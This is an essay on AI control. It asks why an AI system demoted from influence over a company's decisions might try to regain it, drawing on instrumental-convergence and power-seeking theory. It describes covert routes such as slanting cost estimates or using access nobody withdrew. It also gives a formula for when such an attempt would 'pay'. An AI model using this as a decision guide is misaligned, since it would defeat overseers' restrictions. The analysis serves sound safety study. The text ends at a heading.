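# Why an AI denied influence over decisions might try to regain it, and what containment would have to withstand

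## What it means to deny an AI influence

Many organisations now let artificial intelligence (AI) systems take part in their decisions. An organisation that comes to distrust a system can limit or remove its influence. It may stop asking for the system's recommendations, withdraw its permission to spend money or computing time, or confine it to narrow questions. Most writing on the control of AI has dealt with switching a system off, which is more drastic. Limiting a system's influence is a more ordinary measure, but it raises a separate problem because the system still works for the people who distrust it.

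An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions toward an objective, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. People have long delegated work to human agents when they lacked the skill or time to do it themselves, a practice that *Governing AI Agents* (2025) traces through law and economics. An AI's influence is the difference it makes to what an organisation decides. Denying an AI influence means deliberately removing or narrowing that influence while the AI keeps running. Saying that an AI "wants" or "aims at" an outcome means that its behaviour steers toward that outcome, and does not imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

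Suppose that over two years, the AI system at a company with a large research division takes on three jobs: it drafts the annual plan, ranks the research projects competing for money, and divides the computing budget among the teams. An internal review then finds that its rankings consistently favor projects that depend heavily on the AI's own help. Nobody can establish why. It could be a harmless side effect of the system's training, or the system could be pursuing something the company never asked for. Without waiting for an answer, the executives restrict the AI to narrow questions, such as whether a spreadsheet adds up or what a supplier charged last year.

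### Four kinds of influence

Before the demotion the AI had influence of four kinds, and each takes different work to remove.

The most visible form of influence is advice, where the AI recommends and people choose. Even if the executives stop asking for recommendations, the AI's answers to narrow questions can still act as advice. Someone who asks what project A would cost is usually deciding whether it should go ahead, and the answer affects that decision whether or not anyone thinks of it as a recommendation.

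Delegated authority is the power to settle a matter without prior approval. The company's AI had it over computing time, because the teams received whatever the AI allotted. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a study of supply chains, treats such authority as a continuum and separates authority over planning and execution from authority over coordination, the distribution and timing of work across many actors. Coordination gives the most influence over the whole system. Allotting computing time is a form of coordination, since a team without computers cannot run its experiments however high its project ranks. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that organisations adjust an AI's authority continuously as they learn about it, instead of fixing it in advance. Under such a policy, a demotion would be one large step down a scale the company was already using. With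 or without such a policy, the company has to revoke a permission and name a person with the time and knowledge to decide instead.

Control of what decision-makers see is harder to notice. Suppose 200 teams submit proposals and the AI condenses them into a shortlist of twelve, with a page on each. The executives choose freely among the twelve but never see the other 188. Alexandra Dobra-Kiel argues in the World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) that AI's influence now lies partly in such frames, which direct attention before anyone weighs an answer. The article is an opinion piece with little measurement, but the mechanism is fairly clear. Removing this kind of influence is laborious. The company often has no permission to revoke, because nobody granted one. Someone else has to read the proposals, or at least a good sample of them, and the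 company has to find out which of its reports, dashboards and search tools pass through the AI.

The last kind of influence is execution, which means carrying out what others have decided. If the executives resolve to move a third of the computing budget to the battery team, somebody still has to schedule the jobs and decide which ones wait. Whoever carries out instructions has to fill the gaps in them. To remove this influence, the company withdraws the AI's accounts and tools and gives the work to staff or to other software. In this case, at least, the company can check that the removal worked, since access records show what the AI can still reach.

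### Formal and real authority

The executives in the example had the right to approve the annual plan both before and after the demotion, so they must have taken back something other than that right. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. Shareholders have formal authority over a board that they barely control, and the board may in turn follow the top executives, who often rubber-stamp what the divisions send up.

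Their model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and a subordinate, who proposes projects. Each can investigate the projects at some cost in effort. The principal learns what they are worth with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. A principal who knows picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number above 0 and up to 1 that measures how far his choice suits her. She accepts, because a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. Her expected payoff is:

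E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − her cost of investigating

The middle term represents real authority. The subordinate has no right to decide anything, but he gets his way with probability (1 − E)·e.

If the principal gave the subordinate the formal right to decide, he would get his way with probability e, the chance that he knows the projects. If she takes the right back and both keep investigating as hard as before, his chance falls to (1 − E)·e, where E is the chance that she knows them. He loses influence only to the extent that she knows the projects herself. For example, a subordinate who knows the projects nine times in ten drops from 90% to 81% if the principal knows them one time in ten, and to 36% if she knows them six times in ten.

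In the full model, both parties also change how much effort they put into gathering information. A subordinate without the right to decide puts in less, since the principal may overrule him, and the principal puts in more. It would be unwise to count on an AI to put in less. A human subordinate saves himself work that way, but an AI that still has access to the project archive, and reads it whenever somebody asks a question, has no obvious work to save, so it may keep its information advantage.

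Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that keep the principal's own knowledge low. They give the example of company directors who wait for the annual report and then have little choice but to approve it. Trust has the same effect, because the principal checks less when the subordinate is diligent and his interests seem close to hers. Two good years with the AI would have taught the executives to stop reading the proposals. When the doubts come, they have to start checking just when they are most out of practice.

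Taking authority back can also be difficult. The same paper describes arrangements in which a subordinate acts first and the principal can stop him afterwards, but only with considerable effort, as a legislature can remove a president only by impeachment. The principal then steps in only if the loss is large enough to justify that effort. The company would have to rebuild a staff who can rank projects and write a plan, so an AI that steers decisions only slightly off course may never do enough harm to provoke a correction.

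Managers may still refuse to approve what a distrusted system proposes. Rubber-stamping makes sense in Aghion and Tirole's model because the subordinate's preferred project is at least tolerable to the principal. If one of the projects would seriously harm her, an uninformed principal can withhold approval until the subordinate shows her verifiable information that rules that project out. A company that took its doubts about an AI seriously would likewise accept only what somebody can check. That works well for a spreadsheet total but badly for a judgement about which line of research is promising, where checking may take as much effort as redoing the work.

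In the model, a subordinate who can be overruled gains from informing his superior only if he expects her to make a better decision for him with the information than without it. If their interests differ widely, he does better to keep quiet, though he would share more if he had the right to decide. Demotion could therefore leave the executives with less of the information they need. But the human subordinate in the model has something to gain, such as perks or a career, and it is unclear whether an AI has anything comparable. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that faults in their alignment can still do harm.

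*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep formal sign-off. In the example, the executives can quickly cancel the AI's right to allot computing time and still approve a plan built from its cost estimates and summaries of past projects. To find out whether this has happened, they could use the measures Aghion and Tirole suggest: how often superiors overrule a subordinate, whom the decisions benefit, and whose favour people in the organisation seek. If team leaders still word their proposals to suit the AI, it has kept some of its influence.

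### How much influence AI systems have now

Surveys of companies measure the use of AI agents better than they measure the agents' influence. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion report scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. In a survey of 1,667 senior executives by Oxford Economics and IBM, which sells AI systems, 48% said that agents act across workflows, and 75% reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed action driven by AI (EconoTimes, *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*, 2026). Neither figure measures how often an AI's view settles a question of strategy.

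The AI laboratories have published more, at least about research. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released figures on how much of its research and development AI performs. Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. "Led" means that people set a high-level goal, Claude does most of the work from start to finish, and people supervise, check and make the final decision. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous. Anthropic concedes that the line between collaborating and leading is partly subjective.

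People likewise keep the formal authority at OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Real authority is harder to locate, and the scale of the work gives some reason to ask who holds it. 吕 reports that about 30,000 agents run inside Anthropic at any moment. Each week, monitoring software flags around 100,000 of their transcripts, and about 50 reach human reviewers after further filtering. Engineers also check the work they have asked for, so human oversight extends well beyond those 50. Still, *Intelligent AI Delegation* treats it as an open question how many agents one human expert can reliably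 oversee before fatigue and errors set in. In the economists' model, this kind of overload moves real authority downward.

Much of this research goes into successor models, later AI systems that an earlier one helps to design, train or test. The evaluation organisation METR examined how this affects progress at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully retrace the estimate.

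These figures describe research capacity, an AI's ability to produce new knowledge or better AI systems. This capacity depends on the AI's skills, data, computing power and permissions. The company in the example has taken away the AI's computing power and permissions, but the AI still has its skills.

### Demotion compared with shutdown

Shutdown ends everything an AI does and leaves only its past work. A demoted AI still runs, receives questions, and produces answers that people use. The company chose demotion because those answers are valuable, but they also give the AI a way to affect what happens next.

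The AI might try to regain influence openly, by answering its narrow questions well and asking the executives to review the restriction. Nothing in the demotion forbids this. The AI's compliant option is the best course available to it that respects the restriction. An attempt is an unauthorised effort to regain the influence it was denied, such as slanting its answers so that the executives gradually go back to asking for recommendations, or using access that somebody forgot to withdraw.

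An AI could try to regain influence without valuing it for its own sake. Influence may be an instrumental goal, one pursued because it helps to achieve something else. If the company's AI favours some line of research, for example, a say in the budget would help it advance that research. Some theorists expect this pattern to be general because they accept the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that the same instrumental goals are useful for many different final goals.

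### Containment, alignment and corrigibility

The company can hope for safety from three different properties, and people often run them together.

Containment consists of measures that limit what an AI can do, regardless of its aims. In the example, these measures are closed accounts, a restricted set of questions and people who check the answers. While they work, the AI's aims matter much less, because an attempt to regain influence fails. But if the measures leave a gap, the company again depends on what the AI is inclined to do.

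An AI is aligned when it pursues what its developers or users intend. If the executives had been sure the AI was aligned, they would have had little reason to demote it. But even an AI that shares the company's goals might not accept its demotion, because it could think the new human-made plan is bad and conclude that the company would be better off with the AI back in its old job.

Corrigibility is a disposition to accept correction, restriction or shutdown without working against it. A corrigible AI would answer the narrow questions fully and leave the budget alone, even if its aims differed from the company's and it judged the demotion a mistake. It might object once, to the people entitled to hear the objection. Corrigibility is the most useful of the three properties for a company that cannot tell what its AI's aims are. It is also hard to confirm, because in the first month after the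 demotion a corrigible AI may give the same answers as one that is waiting for a better moment to act.

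## The argument that an AI would want lost influence back

An AI needs no pride or resentment to have a reason for wanting its old job back. The usual argument starts from its goals, whatever they happen to be:

1. The AI has goals about the world, beyond giving a good answer to the question in front of it.
2. Influence helps it achieve those goals.
3. Denying it influence leaves the goals unchanged.
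4. So regaining influence would still help it achieve them.

Suppose training has left the company's AI inclined to favor battery research. The demotion removed its permissions but didn't change that inclination, so influence over the budget would be as useful for promoting battery research as it was before.

The conclusion is only that influence would be useful to the AI. It does not yet follow that the AI will try to regain it, and most of the dispute is about whether it would.

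### From chess robots to instrumental convergence

The argument goes back to *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that Steve Omohundro presented at a conference in March 2008. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of that presentation, Omohundro (2009) imagines a robot built only to play chess. If someone switches it off, it plays no more chess, so by its own standard it should try hard to prevent that. Time, space, energy and matter would all help it play, so it has a reason to acquire them too. The argument applies to any machine that picks the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, however it works inside.

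The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name, instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so nobody can infer from an AI's intelligence that its goals are sensible. Bostrom's version of the instrumental convergence thesis predicts that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain instrumental goals, because these help with a wide range of final goals. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming smarter, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Omohundro had called such tendencies drives, a word Bostrom avoids because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return, for example, serves most people's goals even though nobody has a drive to do it.

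Bostrom's list of instrumental goals does not include influence over an organisation, but it does include acquiring resources, and controlling a budget is a way to direct them. Later writers grouped much of the list under the heading of power. Even a modest final goal can give an agent a reason to acquire more resources. An AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to check that it had really made 32, provided that it gave up nothing to get them and had nothing better to do.

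Bostrom attaches other provisos like that one. Technology and resources are worth seeking only if their benefits outweigh what it takes to get them, and Bostrom says nobody fully understands how rivals of similar strength complicate the argument. The most dramatic cases in the paper involve a superintelligence that faces no serious opposition. The company's AI is in nearly the opposite position, since people who already distrust it control its access.

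### Where the premises could fail

The first premise, that the AI wants something, is not obvious. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow asks why a machine could not play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything, as most existing technology does. Gallow grants the premise for the sake of argument, and it has become easier to grant as companies build systems that carry out long plans. But it also matters what the AI wants. In Gallow's example, an AI that aims only to fetch a quart of milk as quickly as possible has no reason to gather resources first, because doing so would slow it down. Similarly, a demoted AI that aims only to get the spreadsheet total right has no use for the computing budget.

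The second premise fails when the AI would get what it wants anyway. If the executives' own plan funds batteries generously, an AI that favours batteries has lost little. Bostrom similarly argues that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may not need much expertise of its own.

The third premise is fairly secure for a plain demotion, which changes the AI's permissions but not the trained system. It is less secure if the AI is also retrained. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to resist changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects this, arguing that rational agents have no general tendency to preserve their goals. This dispute matters to a company only if it plans to retrain its AI after demoting it.

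### A case with four outcomes

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied mathematically how wide a range of goals would lead an agent to avoid shutdown. Their agents move between states of a simplified world and collect a reward in each. They compared which first move would be best under different reward functions, which assign rewards to states. They proved that in many worlds where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown and keep a range of options open.

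As a much smaller example, suppose the company will fund one of four projects: desalination, batteries, vaccines or computer chips. Nobody knows which of them the AI prefers. If the AI stays restricted, the executives will fund desalination. If it regains its freedom, it can steer the money to whichever of the other three it likes best.

If no two of the four projects have the same value, there are 24 ways to rank them from best to worst. Desalination ranks first in six of them, and one of the other three projects ranks first in the remaining 18. If all 24 rankings are equally likely, a randomly chosen goal favours freedom with probability 18/24, or 3/4.

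The result depends on several assumptions:

- The AI cares only about which project gets the money. In particular, it has no objection to disobeying.
- Its values are equally likely to fall in any order, with no ties.
- Once free, it gets the project it picks for certain, and it picks the best one.
- Becoming free costs nothing and cannot fail.

Turner and colleagues define power, roughly, as the value an agent can expect to achieve from a position, averaged over many possible goals. In this case, if the value of each project is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the restricted AI can expect 1/2, the average of one draw, while the free AI can expect 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. (It is a coincidence that this equals the probability above.) Freedom therefore adds 1/4 on average, which gives a first idea of how much value such an AI might give up to get it.

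The agent does not have to be a perfect optimiser. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use a Pac-Man example in which a ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives and eats either a cherry or an apple. If a set of values ranks the ghost first, swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's or with the apple's produces two new sets that favour survival. The theorem generalises this swap. If each setting of a decision procedure that leads to outcome A can be turned into n settings that lead to the group of outcomes B, with no overlaps, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. When one project is compared with three, n is 3. The theorem covers many procedures that do not maximise anything, but not one that makes the same choice whatever its settings.

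Neither theorem describes how training gives a system its goal. Turner and Tadepalli warn that reward modifies a system during training but doesn't ensure that the finished system pursues reward. The 3/4 is a fraction of possible goals, and it can serve as a forecast only if training is about as likely to produce one arrangement of values as another.

### Two objections to counting

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such counts are very informative. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replaces the single state of being shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can wander through but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same mathematics implies that most goals favour entering it. If that is right, offering AIs a Dreamland would be an easy remedy for the danger. One could reply that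 a sophisticated agent would see all those states as much alike, but that means giving up the idea that counting states predicts behaviour.

The objection is especially strong for demotion, because a demoted AI still has some influence. Suppose its answers to narrow questions let it steer the executives toward any of three projects, and full freedom would open three others. With three options on each side, a random goal favours freedom only half the time. So the more influence an AI keeps under a restriction, the weaker the argument that it would want the rest back.

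Thorstad's other objection is to the shuffling of values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but it would be odd to say that he narrowly escaped becoming one. Values are not assigned at random in either his upbringing or an AI's training, and an AI with even a moderate capacity to learn values from reasonably good data might end up with values far from the reversed ones.

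How reassuring this is depends on how precisely developers can choose an AI's goals. Thorstad accepts that training sometimes instils the wrong goal. He cites a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with many keys, collected the keys and ignored the chests. But he thinks such errors shrink as systems become more capable and train on broader data. If he is right, the 3/4 mostly reflects ignorance about the AI, and evidence about how a particular system was trained should replace it.

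### Options and lotteries

Christian Tarsney tries to rescue what is sound in the argument while assuming less about goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, which branches wherever the agent chooses and wherever chance intervenes, and ends in final outcomes. A strategy fixes what the agent does at every point of choice. It therefore gives each final outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls the resulting set of probabilities a lottery. The value of a position t is the value of the best lottery that the agent can obtain from it:

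u(t) = the highest u(l) among the lotteries l available from t

Here u(l) is the lottery's expected utility, the average value the agent places on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Tarsney assumes that the agent always maximises expected utility, and that we know nothing about its goals except that it has some.

So having more options is never worse for such an agent. If one position offers every lottery that another offers, its best lottery is at least as good as the other's. Tarsney proves that if the first position also offers additional lotteries, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it than the other. If the first position extends the other's lotteries in every direction, as a supply of money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

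Suppose the executives simply gave the company's AI its old permissions back. It would still have every option it had under the restriction, so an agent of the kind Tarsney describes would have no reason to refuse.

Trying to regain influence is different from having it because the attempt can fail. Tarsney does not discuss demotion, so the rest of this argument is an inference from the framework. If the AI complies, one lottery open to it is a near certainty of continuing to answer narrow questions. If it makes an attempt, the company may notice and then close more of its access, retrain it or switch it off. Every lottery the attempt offers includes that risk, so none is as safe as the one compliance provides. But compliance may lack the lotteries in which the AI has a large say. In that case, neither set of options contains the other, and the rule that more options are never worse does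 not settle which the AI would choose.

Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which of the two a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof uses the four projects and compares the agent's power in two positions. In position X, the agent can rule out one project, leaving each of the others with a 1/3 chance. In position Y, it can raise one project's chance to 1/2, leaving each of the others with a 1/6 chance.

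| | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that is content with any project except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that cares about only one project | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent prefers X because it wants protection from the one bad result, while the agent with a single favourite result prefers Y. An observer who does not know which kind of goal is more common cannot predict the choice, even with a careful definition of power.

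The same may hold for a choice between complying and trying to regain influence. An AI that only wants to avoid one disaster, such as the closure of the research division, may do well enough by complying, while an AI that cares only about batteries might gamble. Leaving aside the odds and penalties, though, an agent that likes to keep its options open could have a reason to be patient. An AI that complies today can usually still make an attempt next month if the opening remains, whereas one that tries today and fails may never get another chance.

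### From useful to likely

Thorstad separates three claims that the argument tends to run together:

- **Goal realization:** some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve its goals, across a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

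His test case is a bank robbery. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, so the first claim holds for him. That does not mean he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He does pursue money in other ways, such as his monthly salary. Very few people seek control of the world, and most would not want it even if they could have it.

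In the case of the demotion, earning a salary corresponds to the AI's compliant option, and robbing the bank corresponds to trying to regain influence. To predict that the AI would try, one has to assume both that influence would be useful to it and that it cares so little about honesty, or about the executives' right to decide, that the usefulness outweighs this concern.

Thorstad directs most of his criticism at the third claim, and the company's worry does not depend on it. An AI could confirm that worry by shading its cost estimates to get the budget back. It would not be trying to disempower humanity, and its conduct would fall far short of the catastrophe that Thorstad finds poorly supported. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a state may seek power without obliterating its competitors, since it may place some value on the welfare of people elsewhere. This gives some reason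 to doubt that an AI would cause extinction, but much less reason to doubt that it would manoeuvre for influence, as states do all the time.

To see what an AI might value besides its assigned goal, Thorstad tried a thought experiment on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. He told it to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sound moral reasons. This counts against the old idea that an AI would take every instruction literally. But it is weak evidence of how an AI would act, because a system can state the right reasons in a conversation and still act against them when it has tools and a task to finish.

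### Gallow's doubts

Gallow objects to the step from the first claim to the second for a different reason. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow isn't trying to become one, because the effort would outweigh the benefits and would probably fail. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on its drawbacks, the chance of success and the alternatives. Gallow argues that we can't assume the drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence without knowing its desires, because a drawback is whatever the agent does not want, and the argument was supposed to work without that knowledge.

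Gallow then calculates that an agent with random desires, facing a single choice between two courses of action, is as likely to favour one as the other. This is consistent with the 3/4 in the four-project case, because there the AI can choose again once it is free. If freedom led instead to a random draw among the three other projects, their average value would be as likely to fall below the value of desalination as above it, given Gallow's assumption that values spread evenly around their mean. The advantage of freedom therefore comes entirely from the later choice. On these assumptions, an AI that expected to regain influence but to have no control over the result would have no general reason to want it back.

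For choices made in stages, Gallow finds three tendencies. An agent with random desires is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its present desires (in many simple cases, at least) and acts that lead to more choices later. Gallow finds no general tendency toward survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. The tendency toward more choices can even lead an agent to risk its survival. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Most of its possible plans begin with roulette, because only playing leads to further choices. An agent with random desires is therefore more likely to play than to stay safe.

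These tendencies conflict when applied to a demoted AI. An attempt to regain influence could lead to many more choices, but its result depends on how people react, so it also leaves a good deal to chance. A tendency may also be slight. Gallow remarks that someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still unlikely to say either.

### What survives the objections

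*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) defends the argument without relying on random goals. It considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in human correction. Such an agent can expect to achieve less of its goal as long as people might overrule it. This holds for every goal except those that depend on the welfare of the people who hold the veto, and even those give only partial protection. An AI devoted to human welfare would not want to harm humanity, but it might still want to manage the few people who can overrule it.

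Clark accepts much of Gallow's criticism. The argument establishes the direction of the incentive but not its size, so whether the agent complies, makes itself indispensable or seeks influence depends on the drawbacks of each. The incentive can reverse if the agent is unsure of its objective, because it can learn something from a veto about what it should be doing, and under certain conditions it does better to defer. Whether developers can build an AI with that kind of doubt is a question about corrigibility.

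Tarsney replies to the sceptics that convergence is more informative when the power at stake is very large. The framework defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery over outcomes, so no other position can be better for it, whatever it wants, and the difficulty of ranking different kinds of power disappears. Coming close to absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent with a good chance of doing so would be tempted to try unless it already had excellent prospects or trying had very serious downsides. Tarsney thinks convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and closes off other good options.

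Influence over one company's budget is far less than absolute power, so on Tarsney's account the general argument supports only a weak prediction that the demoted AI would want that influence back. The prediction would be stronger for a system that could use its regained position to gain control of much else.

Tarsney also allows that an AI might dislike seeking power for its own sake, as an honest person dislikes stealing. If we know nothing about the AI, such a dislike is no more probable than a liking, so we may still expect it, on balance, to lean toward seeking power. But developers try to train their systems to respect restrictions, and to the extent that they succeed, the assumption that we know nothing about the AI no longer holds. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) likewise treats instrumental convergence as a conditional thesis. It concludes that the philosophical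 criticisms don't remove the safety concern but do change what experiments have to show.

### Routes that need no general drive for power

An AI could try to recover influence even if every argument about convergence failed.

The simplest reason an AI might want lost influence back is that it has a task to finish. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) sums up the case for self-protection with the example of a chess player that cannot play if someone turns it off. The player needs no goal beyond chess to have a reason to stay on. Similarly, suppose executives ask the company's AI to finish the annual plan by Friday, and on Wednesday someone withdraws its access to the budget files, which it needs for the plan. If the AI looks for another way in, it may only be trying to finish the plan. This motive should end with the task, so a company that restricts an AI would do well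 to cancel its outstanding assignments explicitly.

An AI might also try to regain influence because it imitates people. Bostrom suggests that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. Today's language models are not copies of brains, but they learn by predicting human writing, which includes many stories of deputies and advisers who are passed over and work their way back. It also includes stories about machines, such as Isaac Asimov's, which Clark mentions, in which the Machines quietly limit human interference because they calculate that people will be better off. A model in a situation resembling one of these plots may continue the plot without calculating what influence is good for. Human writing also contains people who accept a demotion gracefully, and developers train their models to play a particular character, so imitation could just as well produce acceptance.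 If imitation drives the model's response, details such as how the executives word the announcement might matter more than how much influence is at stake.

Finally, training may instil a habit of getting round obstacles. Developers commonly reward AI agents for completing tasks, and many tasks involve problems such as a missing file, a crashed program or a failed login. An agent that finds a way round them earns the reward. Omohundro predicted in 2008 that capable systems would treat barriers as "problems to solve", but he derived this from their goals, and the argument from habit assumes less. An agent that has learned to get past technical faults might treat a deliberately withdrawn permission as one more fault, just as the agent in Thorstad's example went on collecting keys when it should have been opening chests. Such an agent would get round a pointless restriction as readily as an important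 one, whereas an agent that wanted influence would have no reason to bother with the pointless one.

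## When trying to regain influence would be worth the risk

An AI that has a use for the influence it lost may still do better not to try to regain it. The attempt could fail or require lying, and the job the AI still has may be good enough. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith works out how these considerations combine in the second essay of the 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He writes about AI systems that "go rogue", meaning that they seek power in ways nobody intended, and he worries mainly that humanity could lose control of its future. An earlier version of the argument, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, also applies it to milder conduct, such as manipulating people or interfering with a shutdown. The argument applies equally well to an AI trying to regain a say in a company's budget.

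### What has to be in place first

Carlsmith's conditions concern agency, motivation and incentives.

To try to regain influence, an AI needs enough agency to make plans and let them guide what it does in the case at hand. A language model can write a decent business plan without choosing its words for the effect they will have. The AI also has to stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and the plans it considers have to include a way of going rogue. Most employees never think about embezzling, and would reject the idea if they did. An AI might likewise never consider slanting its cost estimates. It might also overlook a plan that it would have liked, but a company that relies on this is assuming that a capable system will keep missing such plans.

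To have a motive for regaining influence, the AI has to care about outcomes in the world far enough ahead. The company in the example settles its budget once a year, so an AI that never looks beyond this week has nothing to gain from next year's allocation. Developers can't be sure of getting an AI that short-sighted, though. Carlsmith notes that a system trained to be harmless could come to care about harm in the distant future without anyone intending it. He thinks current agents already plan, follow through and care about outcomes, at least weakly. He finds it harder to judge whether they consider rogue plans or look far enough ahead.

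Carlsmith focuses mostly on incentives. An AI that meets the other conditions compares its best rogue option with its best alternative, which after a demotion is to comply. He gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She puts her chances at roughly even, and if she succeeds, she will have to live abroad under another name. Her ambition is how much she wants $10 million on those terms. Her inhibition is how much she minds lying and stealing, her failure aversion is how much she dreads getting caught, and her satisfaction is how well she likes her present job and salary.

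These four factors don't cover everything. The theft might be a lot of work, which is a drawback but hardly an inhibition, and some people would enjoy the scheming. The account also depends on the AI weighing likely consequences, so it does little to explain one that gets around a withdrawn permission out of habit.

### A threshold for the attempt

The trade-off is easier to see as a sum. Let S be the value the AI places on succeeding, F the value of trying and failing, and C the value of the compliant option. Let I be the cost, to the AI, of using means it objects to. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and the AI bears the cost I either way, the attempt is worth

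p·S + (1 − p)·F − I

An attempt pays when this exceeds C. As long as success is better than failure, that happens when

p > (C + I − F) / (S − F)

The chance of success must exceed the right-hand side for the attempt to be worth the risk. The formula simplifies Carlsmith's account, which does not assume that the AI strictly averages over outcomes and applies inhibition mainly to the path that leads to success.

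All the numbers from here on are illustrative. Suppose S = 100, F = 0 and I = 10. Before the demotion, complying is worth 60 to the AI, so an unauthorised attempt to gain more influence would be worth the risk only if its chance of success were above 0.7. The demotion is meant to make the AI safer, but it also cuts the value of complying to 20, which leaves the AI with less to lose and lowers the threshold to 0.3.

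The outcome then depends on how far the demotion reduces the chance of success, which starts at 0.5:

| | Value of complying | Threshold | Chance of success | Does an attempt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demotion | 60 | 0.7 | 0.5 | No |
| After a thorough demotion | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | No |
| After a careless demotion | 20 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Yes |

In the careless case, the executives have demoted the AI but left it the means to regain influence. Perhaps they cancelled its authority over computing time but kept accepting its cost estimates unchecked. The demotion has given the AI a reason to make an attempt, which it didn't have before. With these numbers, demoting the AI is worse than leaving it in its role unless the company reduces the attempt's chance of success to 0.3 or lower.

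The company can also try to change the other terms. If the AI objects strongly enough to deceiving people that I is 80, the threshold after the demotion reaches 1, and no attempt is worthwhile even if success is certain. The threshold also depends on what the AI would win. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of someone who would happily accept a flourishing kingdom but could get it only by bombing it flat. Similarly, a say in the budget is worth less to the AI if people will review every allocation. If that halves S to 50, the threshold doubles to 0.6.

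Punishment would lower F. If failure were worth −50 instead of 0, the threshold would rise from 0.3 to about 0.53. But in the seventh essay of the series, Carlsmith advises great wariness about threats, because the welfare of AI systems may matter. He also thinks that powerful agents committed to harming one another are among the most likely sources of a truly terrible future, and he does not want people to be the first to make such commitments.

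Much of the older writing on AI risk skips this calculation because it concerns a superintelligence that could take over the world almost at will. Such a system hardly needs to consider failure, and with so many routes available, it can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. With p close to 1 and I close to 0, the condition reduces to S > C, so the slightest preference for more power is enough to make the attempt worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks the case for expecting rogue behaviour becomes much less clear once takeover is hard, because the odds of success and the AI's inhibitions then both matter. Societies similarly limit crime both by making theft difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

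### Why an expected restriction can be worse than a present one

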